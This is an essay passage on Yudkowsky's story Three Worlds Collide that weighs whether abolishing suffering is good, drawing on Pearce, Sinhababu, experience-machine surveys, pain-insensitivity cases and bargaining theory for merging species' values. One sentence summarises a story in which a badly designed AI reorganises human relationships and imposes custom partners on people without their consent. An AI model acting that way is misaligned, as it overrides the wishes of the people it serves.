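William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse leave machines almost entirely out of their argument in *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), written for Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. They argue that on most plausible moral views, only a narrow range of futures achieves most of the possible value, and that even a future most people would call a utopia might miss nearly all of it. They think a future's value may be the product of many factors, such as how its people treat digital minds, what they believe about wellbeing and how they use the resources of other stars.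 A hypothetical civilisation that scored 80 per cent on each of five such factors would achieve only about a third of the possible value (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

This version of fragility fits the Superhappies more easily, because it compares a future with the best one possible and so can rate a happy, loving, curious civilisation very low. Even if Akon is right that the converted humans would be only a little less than the ones he knows, humanity could have given up nearly everything it might have become. The Lord Pilot and the Lady 3rd would still disagree about whether a capacity for pain is one of the factors that multiply.

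## What would be lost in a life without suffering?

The Lady 3rd's remark to Akon that a child in pain only calls for it to stop is also a point about adults. They also prefer pleasure to pain, yet many of them hold complicated theories on which pain is valuable, and her people are still trying to understand how the same minds can do both. Children don't share these theories, so people must acquire them later.

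Adults may have invented the philosophy because, for nearly all of history, nobody could do much about pain, so people made the best of it by deciding it was good for them. The history of medicine gives this some support. According to Philosophy Now's *The End of Suffering*, when doctors first offered painless childbirth, some objected that Genesis condemned women to bear children in sorrow. Charles Delucena Meigs, a professor of obstetrics, called labour pains a desirable and healthy expression of the life force. In 1847, a New York medical journal even published the view that surgery could not do without pain. Hardly anyone defends the pain of surgery now that we can avoid it.

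We give children injections even though they want them to stop, but we do it for the sake of the vaccine and would happily switch to one that didn't sting. Most of the usual defences of suffering, such as that it warns us of danger or drives us to do better, also treat pain as something we accept for the sake of another good. Anyone who could have the same goods without pain would be foolish to keep suffering. Akon therefore needs a case in which pain is part of the good itself, so that removing the pain would spoil it.

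Akon points to the Superhappies' own sympathy, and the Lady 3rd replies that he has misread the evidence. Her point is about probability. Suppose Akon starts out thinking there is one chance in ten that her people value the pain they feel for others. If they do, he should expect to see them hurt. He should expect the same if they simply share all feelings and never bothered to leave out the painful ones, so seeing them hurt should leave his estimate at one in ten. He would learn more from their plan to replace the pain with an urge to help once the pain becomes useless.

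Humans can move some way in that direction with practice. Olga Klimecki, Tania Singer and colleagues (2014) showed volunteers films of people suffering. Training in empathy, which meant sharing the distress in the films, made the volunteers feel worse. Later training in compassion, a warm concern for others without sharing their distress, reversed the effect and made the volunteers feel more positive while watching. Shared pain can also make people useless, as it did the Superhappy crew.

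Still, an urge to help is no use when help is impossible. If a friend's daughter has died, you can't undo it, but it would be strange to feel fine. The philosopher Thomas Hurka argues in *Virtue, Vice, and Value* (2001) that being pained by another person's pain is good in itself, because it is the right attitude to something bad. Akon never makes this argument to the Lady 3rd, but if Hurka is correct, people with her rebuilt sympathy would lose something good even if they helped just as many others.

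### Pearce's abolitionism

The best-known human advocate of a life like the Superhappies' is David Pearce, a British philosopher who published *The Hedonistic Imperative* on his website, HedWeb, in 1995. He predicts that genetic engineering and nanotechnology will eliminate unpleasant experience from the whole living world, including animals, over the next thousand years or so. According to the abstract, the world's last unpleasant experience will be "a precisely dateable event".

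Pearce thinks we suffer because suffering was useful to our ancestors' genes. Evolution also made the happiness from good fortune wear off, so lottery winners and newly-weds drift back towards their usual mood, an effect called the hedonic treadmill. He concludes that neither political reform nor personal success can make most people lastingly happy, and that we would have to raise the brain's baseline mood. A few people already have a high baseline and are cheerful for most of their lives without being manic.

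Critics often bring up the rat that presses a lever wired to its brain, ignoring food and sleep. Pearce allows that some of our descendants might choose a human version of this, but he instead proposes what the EA Forum's *David Pearce* page quotes as "information-sensitive gradients of intelligent bliss". If moods now run from −10 to +10, for example, we might redesign ourselves so that they ran from +20 to +40. A person could still be disappointed, by dropping from 35 to 22, and could still prefer one job or friend to another, but would never feel bad. In a 2025 interview with William Joy, Pearce called this a more civilized signalling system. HedWeb's successor manifesto, *The Hedonistic Imperative (2026)*, compares it to a compass, which "can point north without generating cold". The manifesto also concedes that the genetics is far more complicated than it looked in 1995, since thousands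 of gene variants each shift a person's usual mood slightly.

Pearce is a negative utilitarian. Ludwig Raal, who leans towards classical utilitarianism, interviewed him in 2025 and played devil's advocate by looking for value in suffering, but admitted he had little success. The Superhappies sound more like classical utilitarians. They will learn to enjoy art and jokes, but only if their total pleasure does not fall significantly.

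Pearce's most uncomfortable point for Akon is that once we can abolish suffering, keeping it is a choice. Akon's society can evidently numb the ten-year-old's broken finger completely, so somebody has chosen how much it should go on hurting. Pearce expects later generations to find such choices so cruel that they may outlaw deliberately re-creating today's ordinary states of mind.

### Does pleasure show that it is good?

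Pearce mostly assumes that suffering is bad. Neil Sinhababu tries to prove something close to this. If his proof works, it would give us a reason to trust our belief about pleasure and pain, even though evolution explains that belief as easily as it explains our less reliable ones. De Lazari-Radek and Singer lacked such a reason.

Sinhababu begins *The epistemic argument for hedonism* by challenging nearly all moral belief. People disagree about fundamental moral questions, and whenever they do, at least one side is wrong. So a great many moral beliefs are false, and the processes that produce them are unreliable. He cites the end of the *Odyssey*, where Telemachus hangs twelve servant women for insolence and for sleeping with his mother's suitors, and Homer treats it as a minor part of a happy ending. If moral intuition could go so badly wrong in a great civilisation, we shouldn't assume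 that ours is reliable.

Sinhababu thinks one belief survives, that pleasure is good. You can tell this by attending to a pleasure, just as you can tell that a lemon's yellow is bright by attending to your experience of it. When he occasionally doubts this, he eats or drinks something tasty and becomes convinced again. He argues that this kind of introspection is reliable because animals that couldn't tell what they were experiencing would have made fatal mistakes about their surroundings. The belief that pleasure is good is a by-product of this general ability, so Street's argument that evolution shaped our values without regard to their truth doesn't apply to it. Sinhababu's proof would work on Babyeaters too. An adult that attended to its own pains would have to admit that they were bad, and that the same pains in a child were just as bad.

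When we enjoy something, we may be noticing goodness, or only noticing that we like it. Carlsmith argues in *Against meta-ethical hedonism* (2022) that if the value of pleasure is something beyond the feeling, then being directly acquainted with the feeling doesn't acquaint us with the value. Sinhababu avoids this problem by saying that goodness is pleasure, as water is H₂O. But then he needs to show that moral words refer to the feeling we find when we look inward.

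He attempts this in *Pleasure is goodness; morality is universal*. He says that good events are those that should please every possible moral perceiver, and that feelings such as hope, like pictures, are accurate when they resemble what they represent. He argues that because hope is pleasant, it resembles only pleasure, so everyone should hope for more pleasure in the world. The claim about resemblance is weak. Fear of a tiger is accurate if the tiger is dangerous, although fear is nothing like a tiger. A Babyeater could say that hope is accurate when we hope for the right things, and that we don't yet know which things those are.

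Even if introspection reveals that pleasure is good, it can't show that nothing else is. Sinhababu himself says that it tells us only about experiences. He rules out other goods by his earlier argument that our remaining moral beliefs are unreliable, so whether we reject those goods depends on how far we accept that argument. People who are more confident that truth or loyalty matters than that disagreement discredits their belief will keep that belief. The Lady 3rd seems to be one of them, since she lists truth as a separate preference alongside pleasure.

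### The experience machine

The most famous argument against hedonism, the view that only pleasure and the absence of pain make a life go well, comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he imagined a machine that could give you any experiences you wanted. While inside, you would think you were writing a great novel or making a friend, but you would be "floating in a tank, with electrodes attached to your brain" (quoted in Philosophy Break's *Does Nozick's Experience Machine Refute Hedonism?*).

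Nozick thought that most people would refuse to plug in for life. He suggested that we want to do certain things, not just have the experience of doing them. We also want to be a certain sort of person, and someone floating in a tank isn't brave, kind, witty or anything else in particular. Finally, we want contact with a reality that people did not make. If we care about any of these, something matters besides how our lives feel from the inside.

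Nozick was right about most people's first reaction. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* reports that 84 per cent of the people Dan Weijers asked in 2014 preferred reality, as did 71 per cent of those who read a shorter version by Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven in 2018. But people might also refuse because they distrust the machine, are squeamish about the tank, or dislike giving up the life they have.

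De Brigard (2010), in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, tested this last possibility by reversing the question. In his version, as The Chronicle of Higher Education retold it, a man comes to your door, explains that your brain has been plugged into an experience machine by mistake, apologises, and asks whether you would like to be unplugged. De Brigard used three groups of 24 students. He told one group nothing about their real lives, another that they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco, and the third that they were really prisoners in a maximum-security jail.

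Weijers tried a different way to remove attachment to the present. He asked about a stranger, Boris, who has spent half his life in a machine and half in reality without noticing the switches, and who has had nearly all his best experiences in the machine.

| Question | Preferred reality |
|---|---|
| Would you enter Nozick's machine? (79 people) | 84% |
| Would you enter it, in the shorter version? | 71% |
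| Would you leave it, knowing nothing about your real life? (24 students) | 54% |
| Would you leave it to be a rich artist? (24 students) | 50% |
| Would you leave it to be a prisoner? (24 students) | 13% |
| Which life should Boris choose? (82 people) | about 45% |

De Brigard concluded that people refuse Nozick's machine mainly out of status quo bias, a tendency to prefer whatever they already have, and that their refusal is not evidence that they value reality. He repeated this in *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025), adding that people find real fulfilment in virtual worlds such as Second Life. His figures support a weaker conclusion, that people seem to value reality somewhat, though much less than avoiding prison. About half the students wanted to leave the machine even when they knew nothing about the life outside. If they had cared only about keeping what they had, most would have stayed.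 With only 24 students in a group, though, a result of 50 per cent could easily be off by 20 points in either direction.

Preferring the life you have is not always a bias. The philosopher Basil Smith argued that people may be trying to keep their existing relationships, which is sensible. Weijers took up his suggestion in *Experience machine experiments* (2018), a survey that varied which relationships the choice would leave people with. The wording of the question about Boris matters in a similar way. *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, Richard Rowland's 2017 reply to De Brigard and Weijers, notes that Weijers asked what would be best for Boris to do for himself, so readers were meant to ignore anyone who might miss him. Some people who refuse the machine would still advise a stranger to enter it for good. In *The experience machine and the expertise defense*, Guido Löhr reports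 evidence that philosophers can be inconsistent in similar ways.

Stevenson (2018), in *Experience Machines, Conflicting Intuitions and the Bipartite Characterization of Well-being*, interprets the conflicting answers as judgements about a trade-off between different things that make a life go well. That seems the most sensible reading of the table. People will give up some reality for enough happiness, but they will also give up some happiness for enough reality, which a strict hedonist would never do.

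But the Superhappies do not live in a machine, so none of this tells us much about them. As All The Tropes noticed, they have real friends and make real discoveries. Hindriks and Douven came closer to the Lady 3rd's proposal by replacing the machine with a pill. They offered some people a pill that would give them pleasant experiences and others a pill that would help them function better overall. People were more willing to take the pills than to enter the machine, especially the pill that improved functioning. This suggests that many of those who refuse the machine would accept a change that made them feel better while they went on living among other people.

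De Brigard's work does give Akon a reason to distrust himself. In 2006, Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed the reversal test as a check for status quo bias. Under this test, someone who thinks less of something would be bad should consider whether more would be good. If they reject that too, they should explain why the present amount is about right. Akon doesn't want humans to suffer less, at least if the Superhappies arrange it, but nothing suggests that he wants children to feel broken fingers more sharply. He could reply that his society chose its level of pain carefully, but he has just admitted to the Confessor that he has gone along with society all his life and never thought the matter through.

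The question the Confessor uses to settle Akon's doubt doesn't help either. He asks whether Akon would like a life without pain or sorrow, "having sex all day long", and someone might reject the whole offer because they dislike the second part.

### The Savage and the pills

In Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* (1932), happiness also comes with the loss of other things. The novel's World State breeds people for their jobs, trains them as infants to like their place in society, and gives them a drug called soma for any sadness that remains. John, known as the Savage, grew up outside it on a reservation. He argues with Mustapha Mond, one of the State's ten rulers, and says he wants God, poetry, real danger, freedom, goodness and sin. Mond tells him that he is claiming the right to be unhappy, which includes the right to grow old and ugly, to have cancer and typhoid, and to live in constant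 fear of tomorrow. After a long silence, John says he claims them all.

John's answer is stirring, but Mond supplied the list of miseries. John asked for poetry and freedom, and accepted typhoid only because Mond told him they came together. The 2026 manifesto on HedWeb makes a similar reply to Huxley, saying that someone who feels wonderful and keeps their full powers of thought and motivation is nothing like the novel's drugged citizens. The Superhappies have kept their curiosity and science, and their rulers do not keep them stupid. Huxley's World State also gives people a monthly dose that floods the body with adrenalin, so that they get the benefits of rage and fear without anything to be angry or afraid about. John's complaint applies well to this dose, because he wants real danger and it supplies only the feeling.

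Yudkowsky's essay *Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)* (2007) makes the same complaint. The futurist Gregory Stock had told an audience that pills would one day replace the joy of scientific discovery. Yudkowsky told him afterwards that such pills were probably possible but that he wouldn't take them. Stock said they would be so much better that the real thing couldn't compete, and Yudkowsky answered that he would therefore make sure never to start. He wants both to make discoveries and to enjoy making them, and a pill would supply only the enjoyment. The title includes "alone" because he doesn't claim that the joy is worthless.

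In the weeks before *Three Worlds Collide*, Yudkowsky wrote a series of posts on what he called fun theory, about what a good future would be like to live in. In *High Challenge* he argued that a game you could win by pressing a button would not be worth playing, and that people need difficult goals. *Complex Novelty* uses the example of a man in a Greg Egan novel who can edit his own mind, makes himself love carving table legs, and has carved over 160,000 of them. Yudkowsky thought a good life should instead keep teaching you something new. In *Emotional Involvement* he added that our strongest feelings should be about real people and real consequences.

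Hardly any of this needs suffering. Challenge requires that you might fail, but failing doesn't have to hurt very much. Novelty and real relationships don't require pain either, and the Superhappies have both. Yudkowsky's post *Serious Stories* (January 2009) addresses the problem directly. He noticed that the stories people most admire, from the *Iliad* to *Romeo and Juliet*, are nearly all tragic, and he quoted the novelist Orson Scott Card's remark that stories are about people's pain. As a boy he had failed at fiction because he wanted things to go well for his characters. If things went that well in real life, nobody's life would make a serious story again.

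Yudkowsky hesitated over Pearce's proposal, but he did not conclude that people should go on suffering for the sake of literature. He tentatively preferred to remove the pains that break people or go on pointlessly, make pleasures stronger, and not hurry over the rest. This position is more moderate than the Lord Pilot's, and closer to the Lady 3rd's than to the Savage's. It is also hard to test, since we love tragedies partly because they happen to somebody else. Most people who admire *Romeo and Juliet* would be horrified if it happened to their daughter. The ending in which humans accept the Superhappies' terms closes with "And he lived happily ever after", which readers seem to find one of the saddest lines in the story.

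### People who feel no pain

A few people live without pain, and the injuries most of them suffer show why evolution kept it. In 2006 James Cox, Geoffrey Woods and colleagues described three related families in northern Pakistan with a mutation in a gene called SCN9A, which nerves need to send pain signals. Those affected could feel touch, warmth and pressure, but nothing hurt. All of them had bitten and injured their lips or tongues in early childhood, and two had lost the tip of the tongue. The researchers had first heard of a boy of about ten who performed in the street, putting knives through his arms and walking on burning coals. He died on his fourteenth birthday after jumping off a roof, before they could meet him.

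Paul Brand, a surgeon who worked with leprosy patients, spent years trying to give them a warning without pain, and concluded that the warning had to hurt and that the patient must have no control over it. Leprosy destroys nerves, so patients wear away their own fingers and feet without noticing. Brand's team built gloves and shoes with pressure sensors that set off a buzzer or a light, but patients ignored the signals when they were busy. When the team switched to electric shocks, patients turned the device off before doing something that would set it off.

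This is the best evidence against Pearce's compass, though it isn't conclusive. Brand's patients had to notice a signal and then care about it, while someone with Pearce's gradients would feel the fall from 35 to 22 directly and dislike it. Nobody has tested whether a mild loss of pleasure can make a person drop a hot pan as fast as agony does. The Superhappies also control their own biology well enough that they may not need a warning system like the human one.

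Jo Cameron, a retired Scottish teacher, is a much more encouraging case. She came to researchers' attention in her sixties, when she needed almost no painkillers after a normally very painful hand operation. Abdella Habib, Cox and colleagues reported in 2019 that she carries an unusual deletion near a gene called FAAH, along with a common variant of the gene itself. FAAH breaks down anandamide, a substance in the body that acts on the same receptors as cannabis, and she has unusually high levels of it. She has felt little pain all her life, including in childbirth, and her wounds heal fast. She also got the lowest possible score on a standard anxiety questionnaire and said she doesn't panic, even in a recent traffic accident.

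Cameron's life doesn't seem empty. She worked, married and brought up children. But she often burned herself on the oven and noticed only when she smelled burning flesh, and she learned that her hip had failed only when she could no longer walk properly. She is also forgetful, which the researchers thought might be another effect of the anandamide. Because she is only one person, we can't tell how much of her cheerfulness comes from her genes, and nobody knows what a whole society of people like her would be like. Still, she seems to be good evidence that a person can have much less pain and fear and remain recognisably human.

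Some evidence bears on Akon's worry about sympathy. Nicolas Danziger and colleagues (2006) asked twelve people with congenital insensitivity to pain to judge how much other people were hurting. They underestimated the pain when they only read about an injury or watched one happen without seeing the victim react. When they saw the victims' faces, they judged about as well as anyone else, and those with more emotional empathy judged the pain to be greater. They had apparently learned to care about pain without ever feeling it.

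### Grief, embarrassment and heartbreak

The Lady 3rd's list of bodily pain, embarrassment and romantic troubles leaves out grief. Her people would presumably remove grief too, and it is the suffering humans are least willing to give up.

Evidence from bereaved spouses complicates the usual defence of grief. On that defence, grief is part of love, the form it takes once the person is gone, so whoever would not grieve did not love. George Bonanno and colleagues (2002) followed 205 people who had taken part in a study of older married couples and later lost their husbands or wives. About 46 per cent showed little depression either before the death or in the eighteen months after it. The researchers found no sign that these people had been colder or less happily married than the others, though most of them did have painful moments of missing their spouses.

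So a person can love someone and then suffer much less than we might expect. This troubled the philosopher Dan Moller, who argued in *Love and Death* (2007) that when we recover so quickly, we lose sight of how much the person mattered to us. His argument fits Hurka's view that sorrow is the right attitude to a loss, but it leaves open how much sorrow is enough. A widow who still feels a pang on her husband's birthday after thirty years has not forgotten him, and she understands his death as well as a widow who has spent those years unable to get out of bed. Pearce might say that even the pang could be sweet, as fond memories sometimes are. Many people would reject that idea, and it is hard to say whether love requires the pain or they have just never known love without it.

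Embarrassment is useful to other people, although it looks like the easiest to give up because few would miss it in themselves. Matthew Feinberg, Robb Willer and Dacher Keltner (2012) found that people who embarrass easily tend to be more generous, and that observers trust a person more after seeing them react with embarrassment. A blush is hard to fake, so others can take it as a sign that you care what they think. The Superhappies don't need this signal because they share each other's minds. Humans who lost embarrassment but kept their private minds would lose one of the ways they recognise people they can rely on. Here the Lady 3rd's offer makes more sense as a whole than in parts, since she also wants humans to accept her people's way of sharing thoughts.

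Heartbreak differs from the other three because it results from someone else's choice. We could abolish it by altering the person who is rejected so that they don't mind, or by altering the person who would have rejected them so that they never want to. Many people would accept the first change temporarily, to get through a bad month. The second interferes with the other person's freedom not to love us, which is what makes being loved valuable. Yudkowsky had recently written a story on this theme, *Failed Utopia #4-2*, in which a badly designed AI settles the troubles between the sexes by sending the men to Mars and the women to Venus and giving them all custom-made partners. The hero's new companion is perfect for him, but he is appalled because he was already married.

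The Lady 3rd doesn't say which kind of change she has in mind. Her people may need neither, if lovers who share minds are never surprised by what the other wants. But love could still be unrequited between two people who understood each other perfectly, and to end that, somebody would have to stop wanting something.

### When there is nothing left to repair

Akon jokes to his officers that he has gone entire hours without being in pain, and that on the whole it wasn't that bad an experience. The joke is fair, because people who defend suffering mostly try to avoid it. Perhaps they fear losing the purpose that comes from having something to put right more than they fear losing the pain.

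Nick Bostrom spends most of *Deep Utopia* (2024) on this fear. Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher who founded the World Transhumanist Association with Pearce in 1998, had been best known for writing about how technology could destroy humanity. In this book he imagines that everything has gone well. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander explained in a review that year that most earlier utopias still have problems but handle them better. For example, a fair government shares out scarce goods and good doctors treat illness. In Bostrom's "solved world", machines do all the work so well that much of our leisure loses its point too. There is no reason to exercise if a pill keeps you fit, or to practise the piano if you can have the skill installed. People can also alter their own minds at will, so they could feel fulfilled whatever they did.

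Bostrom replies that people in such a world could have enormous pleasure, which he doesn't think we should dismiss. Their experiences could also be rich and varied, including the appreciation of beauty and truth. They could do things for their own sake, and they could set themselves artificial goals, as golfers do when they agree to get a ball into a hole the hard way. They could also find some purposes in their ties to other people and to traditions, since no machine can keep your promise to a dead friend for you.

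His list doesn't include bodily pain, disease or fear. But his artificial goals work only if people care about reaching them. A golfer who felt equally good about every shot would have no reason to play any of them carefully. People could still care in this way with Pearce's gradients, but not in a life of constant bliss.

The Superhappies have not yet reached the situation Bostrom describes. They travel between stars hoping to meet someone, and when they find creatures in pain they know exactly what to do. Helping seems to be the most serious purpose anyone in their civilisation has, and it depends on others' suffering. If they repaired every species they could reach, the kiritsugu would have no more emergencies to deal with, and the Lady 3rd would need another purpose, such as a game.

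## Is the Superhappies' offer to merge values a fair compromise?

The Lady 3rd wants to take human suffering away, but she also proposes to "combine and compromise the utility functions of the three species" until each species finds the result good enough, and to compensate each one for every change the others ask of it. This is an example of value merging, a settlement in which parties change their goals toward one another's and then pursue the combined goals together.

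| Species | What it gives up | What it gets |
|---|---|---|
| Babyeaters | Eating conscious children; pain, embarrassment and romantic trouble | Two more species that eat their own young |
| Humans | Pain, embarrassment and romantic trouble; their refusal to eat children | Safety for conscious Babyeater children; Superhappies who joke and make art humans like; "untranslatable 2" |
| Superhappies | Some of their taste for simple pleasures; their refusal to eat children | Neighbours who no longer suffer; sex with humans, using mechanical aids |

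The Babyeaters' infants would still run away, scream and make simple spoken objections, but they would not become self-aware until after the hunt. Humans and Superhappies would both bear extra infants and eat most of them at almost the last stage before consciousness. The translation program has no word for Untranslatable 2, which the Lady 3rd believes would enhance what humans call love. She also insists that her own people's total pleasure must not fall significantly, and says that they will learn to joke but will not lie.

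Akon points out to his officers that this is more than humans were going to offer the Babyeaters, since nobody aboard had thought of compensating them. He has the impression that the Superhappies would have proposed the same terms if they had been the weaker side. Many readers thought the terms were preposterous. To decide who is right, we need some idea of what makes a compromise between utility functions fair.

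### Adding up what different minds want

The simplest method is to multiply each party's utility by a weight and add the results:

W = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂

The weighted sum w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ combines the scores U₁ and U₂ that the two parties give an outcome, and the weights w₁ and w₂ set how much each party counts. The economist John Harsanyi's 1955 paper *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* argued that a consistent ranking on behalf of several people has to take this form. If the combined ranking places two options level whenever every party is indifferent between them, its score for an outcome can depend only on the parties' own scores. If it also scores gambles as each party does, by averaging over the possible outcomes, then a coin toss between two outcomes must score halfway between them, both for each party and for the group. Apart from adding a constant,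 a weighted sum is the only rule that always preserves these halfway points.

Imagine that humans and Superhappies rate three futures as follows. The numbers are invented, and they leave out the Babyeaters to keep things simple.

| Future | Humans | Superhappies | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans stay as they are | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Superhappies convert humans completely | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
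| The two species merge | 4 | 9 | 13 | 36 |

If both sides count equally, the merger scores highest, with 13, because the Superhappies lose little by letting humans keep their art and love, which matter a great deal to humans.

The table gives each species 10 for its favourite future and 0 for its least favourite, but a human 10 and a Superhappy 10 may not be comparable. In *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), the mathematician John Nash noted that if a function u describes someone's preferences, then au + b describes them equally well for any positive a, just as Celsius and Fahrenheit describe the same temperatures. If we triple the human scores, they still describe the same preferences, but the total for staying as they are becomes 30, against 21 for the merger. If we multiply the Superhappy scores by five instead, full conversion beats the merger by 50 to 49. The merger has the highest total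 only if one human point is worth between 0.25 and 1.5 Superhappy points.

Harsanyi knew about this problem, and his paper begins by conceding that critics had defeated the naive idea of welfare as a sum of measurable, comparable utilities. He thought people could still make rough comparisons by imagining themselves in one another's place, since human minds work in broadly the same way. This method does not help much with Superhappies, who store thoughts and genes in the same chemical and think perhaps twenty times as fast as we do. If a minute of their pleasure counts for twenty minutes of ours, they could outweigh humans in nearly every dispute. Nozick raised this worry in the same book as his experience machine. He imagined a "utility monster" that gains so much from other people's sacrifices that a utilitarian would have to sacrifice everyone to it.

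The Superhappies' offer might include a way to compare what different minds feel. They learn what another mind feels by having sex with it, and untranslatable 2 would let them do this with humans. But humans would get it only after accepting the terms, too late for the comparison to help them decide.

### What happens without a deal

Nash avoided comparing the two sides' scores by asking what two rational bargainers would agree to. His solution starts from the disagreement point, which is what each side gets if the talks fail. For every possible deal, we calculate how much each side gains over that point and multiply the two gains, then choose the deal with the largest product. Tripling the human scores triples every product, so the chosen deal stays the same.

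*Gains from trade*, a LessWrong post about bargaining, objects that a product of utilities makes no intrinsic sense. The product doesn't measure anything, but there is still a reason to care about it. At the deal where it is largest, any small change that raised one side's gain by 1 per cent would lower the other's by at least 1 per cent.

Suppose that failed talks would leave both species with 0, perhaps because they would destroy each other. The merger is then best by Nash's rule too, with a product of 36 against 0 for either of the other futures. A gamble with five chances in six of the merger and one in six of leaving humans alone would do slightly better. It would be worth 5 to the humans and 7.5 to the Superhappies on average, for a product of 37.5. The post also mentions the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same share of the most it could have hoped for. With these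 numbers, each side would get 6 on average, from two chances in three of the merger and one in three of leaving humans alone. Instead of gambling, the two sides could get a similar result by leaving some of the human colonies as they are. Either settlement would be better for humans than the plain merger.

But the crew does not expect both species to lose everything, and the merger looks very different from other disagreement points.

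| If there is no deal | Disagreement point | Humans' gain from merging | Superhappies' gain from merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each side destroys the other | (0, 0) | +4 | +9 |
| Humans cut the link between them | (10, 0) | −6 | +9 |
| Superhappies impose conversion | (0, 10) | +4 | −1 |

When Akon first hears the offer, he knows of no way to keep the Superhappies out, which puts him in the last row. Humans should accept there, and the merger is a gift by this reckoning, since the Superhappies could instead convert everybody and keep the extra point. Minutes later, the Engineer explains how to cut the link. That puts the humans roughly in the middle row, though refusing is worth less than 10 because they would abandon the Babyeater children. The Lady 3rd has not changed her terms, but accepting them now looks like a heavy loss.

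It is also odd to call something a gift when the giver created the alternative. A robber who takes your wallet and hands back your bus fare has given up money he could have kept, but the bus fare is not a gift. Nash's *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953) extends his bargaining theory to cases where the parties can make threats. This kind of theory can help predict what a threat will gain you, but not whether you had any right to make it.

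The Lady 3rd would deny that she is making a threat, because her people would convert humans for the children's sake whether or not it got them a better bargain. The offer is generous if they have the right to do that, and extortion on milder terms if they don't. Fairness therefore depends on whether humans are entitled to stay as they are, which we can't determine from each species' utilities.

### The case for compromise

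Brian Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, gives the most straightforward argument for settling. He imagines deep ecologists, who want to preserve wild ecosystems despite the suffering in them, competing for control of the future with animal welfarists, who want to end that suffering even if most wild habitats disappear. Each side has an even chance of winning and scores 100 if it wins and 0 if it loses, so fighting has an expected value of 50 for each. But the ecologists care more about large, majestic animals than about termites, and some might accept robot animals that cannot suffer. The welfarists could therefore leave the ecologists what they care about most and still remove about 60 per cent of the suffering animals. Each side would then get about 60 for certain.

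Weak parties can gain from compromise too. In Tomasik's example, ecologists have an 80 per cent chance of winning a fight against welfarists. Under Nash's bargaining rule, the two sides reach a compromise worth about 88 to the ecologists and 34 to the welfarists, compared with 80 and 20 if they fight.

The same reasoning applies to the Superhappies. If humans have a chance p of winning a war, fighting is worth 10p to them and 10(1 − p) to the Superhappies. The merger is better for humans if p is below 40 per cent, and better for the Superhappies if p is above 10 per cent. Both sides therefore prefer the merger if p is between 10 and 40 per cent, but the crew thinks it is close to zero.

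In 2009 Robin Hanson wrote that every side can expect to get more of what it wants from compromise than from all-out conflict. A colleague asked on the economics site Econlib (2009) why this should be true if some people are better at conflict than others. Tomasik can answer most of this, because on his account a better fighter gets better terms. War also wastes things that both sides could have shared, so some deal should usually suit them both. But a side that can win with almost no losses has no selfish reason to compromise, so a weak neighbour would have to depend on its kindness.

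Tomasik admits that such a bargain gives more to whoever has more power, which conflicts with our feeling that everyone deserves an equal say. So he gives good reasons to think compromise is prudent, but he doesn't show that it is fair.

Compromise doesn't suit everyone, either. Tomasik imagines someone who thinks that a brain's value grows with the square of its size. To them, an even chance of using all the reachable matter for one brain is worth twice as much as a guarantee of half the matter, because a brain made from half the matter is worth only a quarter as much. The Lord Pilot may feel something similar about humanity. If he thinks being altered makes people almost worthless, the merger's value to him falls from 4 towards 0, and even a small chance of staying unaltered is worth more. This attitude is easier to defend if value is fragile, as Yudkowsky claims, because a future that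 preserves most of what we value might still be worth little.

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, explains why merging values can work better than splitting the difference. People who care only about bliss and people who care mainly about wisdom could divide their resources equally, but they could also build one society whose members are both blissful and wise, which Moorhouse and MacAskill call a hybrid good. The Lady 3rd is good at finding hybrid goods. If she had split the difference with the Babyeaters, they would be eating half as many conscious children, but she found a way for them to eat their children without anyone suffering.

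A compromise that combines two sets of values can still lose what mattered in them. The Babyeaters admire a parent who overcomes love for a child, and it is hard to see what a parent would have to overcome to eat something that was never conscious. They might regard the new winnowing as Nozick's readers regarded the tank in his experience machine. Moorhouse and MacAskill make a similar point about two people who both care about worship but disagree over which god to worship. No single act of worship would satisfy both, and each might find it easier to reach a deal with an environmentalist.

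Forethought also considers dividing the universe, with people of ordinary moral views turning the Milky Way into their utopia and utilitarians taking the other galaxies. One exasperated reader of the story asked why the three species couldn't likewise leave one another alone. Such a division works if each side cares mainly about what happens in its own territory, but the Superhappies care about human children wherever they live, just as the Lady Sensory cares about Babyeater children.

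People who care that much about others are also easy to blackmail. Another reader suggested that the humans threaten to hurt themselves unless the Superhappies improve their offer, which Akon never tries. Moorhouse and MacAskill give nearly the same example, in which Alice knows Bob cares about animals and threatens to mistreat them unless he makes concessions. They worry that if people carried out even a small share of such threats, the harm could outweigh much of what everyone gains from trade.

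### Babies for jokes

A commenter under *In Praise of Baby-Eating* thought the Superhappies offered no real choice, and summed up the exchange as humans having to eat their children and like it while the Superhappies made art and told jokes. A reader on LessWrong said the art was worth practically nothing to people who would lose their identity to get it.

Yudkowsky partly agreed about where the Superhappies had gone wrong. He said they don't seem as attached as humans to their present personalities or to individual choice, and that as far as they can tell, they are just trading utility on good terms. A Superhappy who takes up jokes has learned something new, but a human who stops feeling embarrassment may think a different person has taken their place. If the Superhappies overlooked this, they overestimated what the merger is worth to humans. If that value is 1 instead of 4, the merger's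 total falls from 13 to 10, which is no better than leaving humans alone.

Readers suggested several improvements to the offer. One pointed out that humans had never asked the Superhappies to change, so the Superhappies could stay as they were and in return demand less, perhaps only an end to bodily pain and the worst anxiety and depression. Another proposed that children grow up with pain switched off and that adults be free to turn it on. That would answer the Lady 3rd's complaint that children have not chosen to suffer, and adults who think pain is valuable could still have it.

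Akon never raises any of this. The Lady 3rd calls her plan the obvious starting point for further negotiations and says she ought to have heard the humans' ideas before giving her own. Akon accepts her first offer, adding only that humanity may later ask for other things. Some of the imbalance is therefore his fault, although she had just reminded him that Babyeater children were dying while he thought.

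Jokes may have been the wrong thing for the Superhappies to offer. Tomasik mentions research on sacred values, which suggests that offering people money to give one up can make them less willing to do so, but that they may give up one sacred value for another. When Akon persuades himself to accept, he talks about saving the Babyeaters' children, the only part of the offer he holds as sacred as human nature, and doesn't mention Superhappy art.

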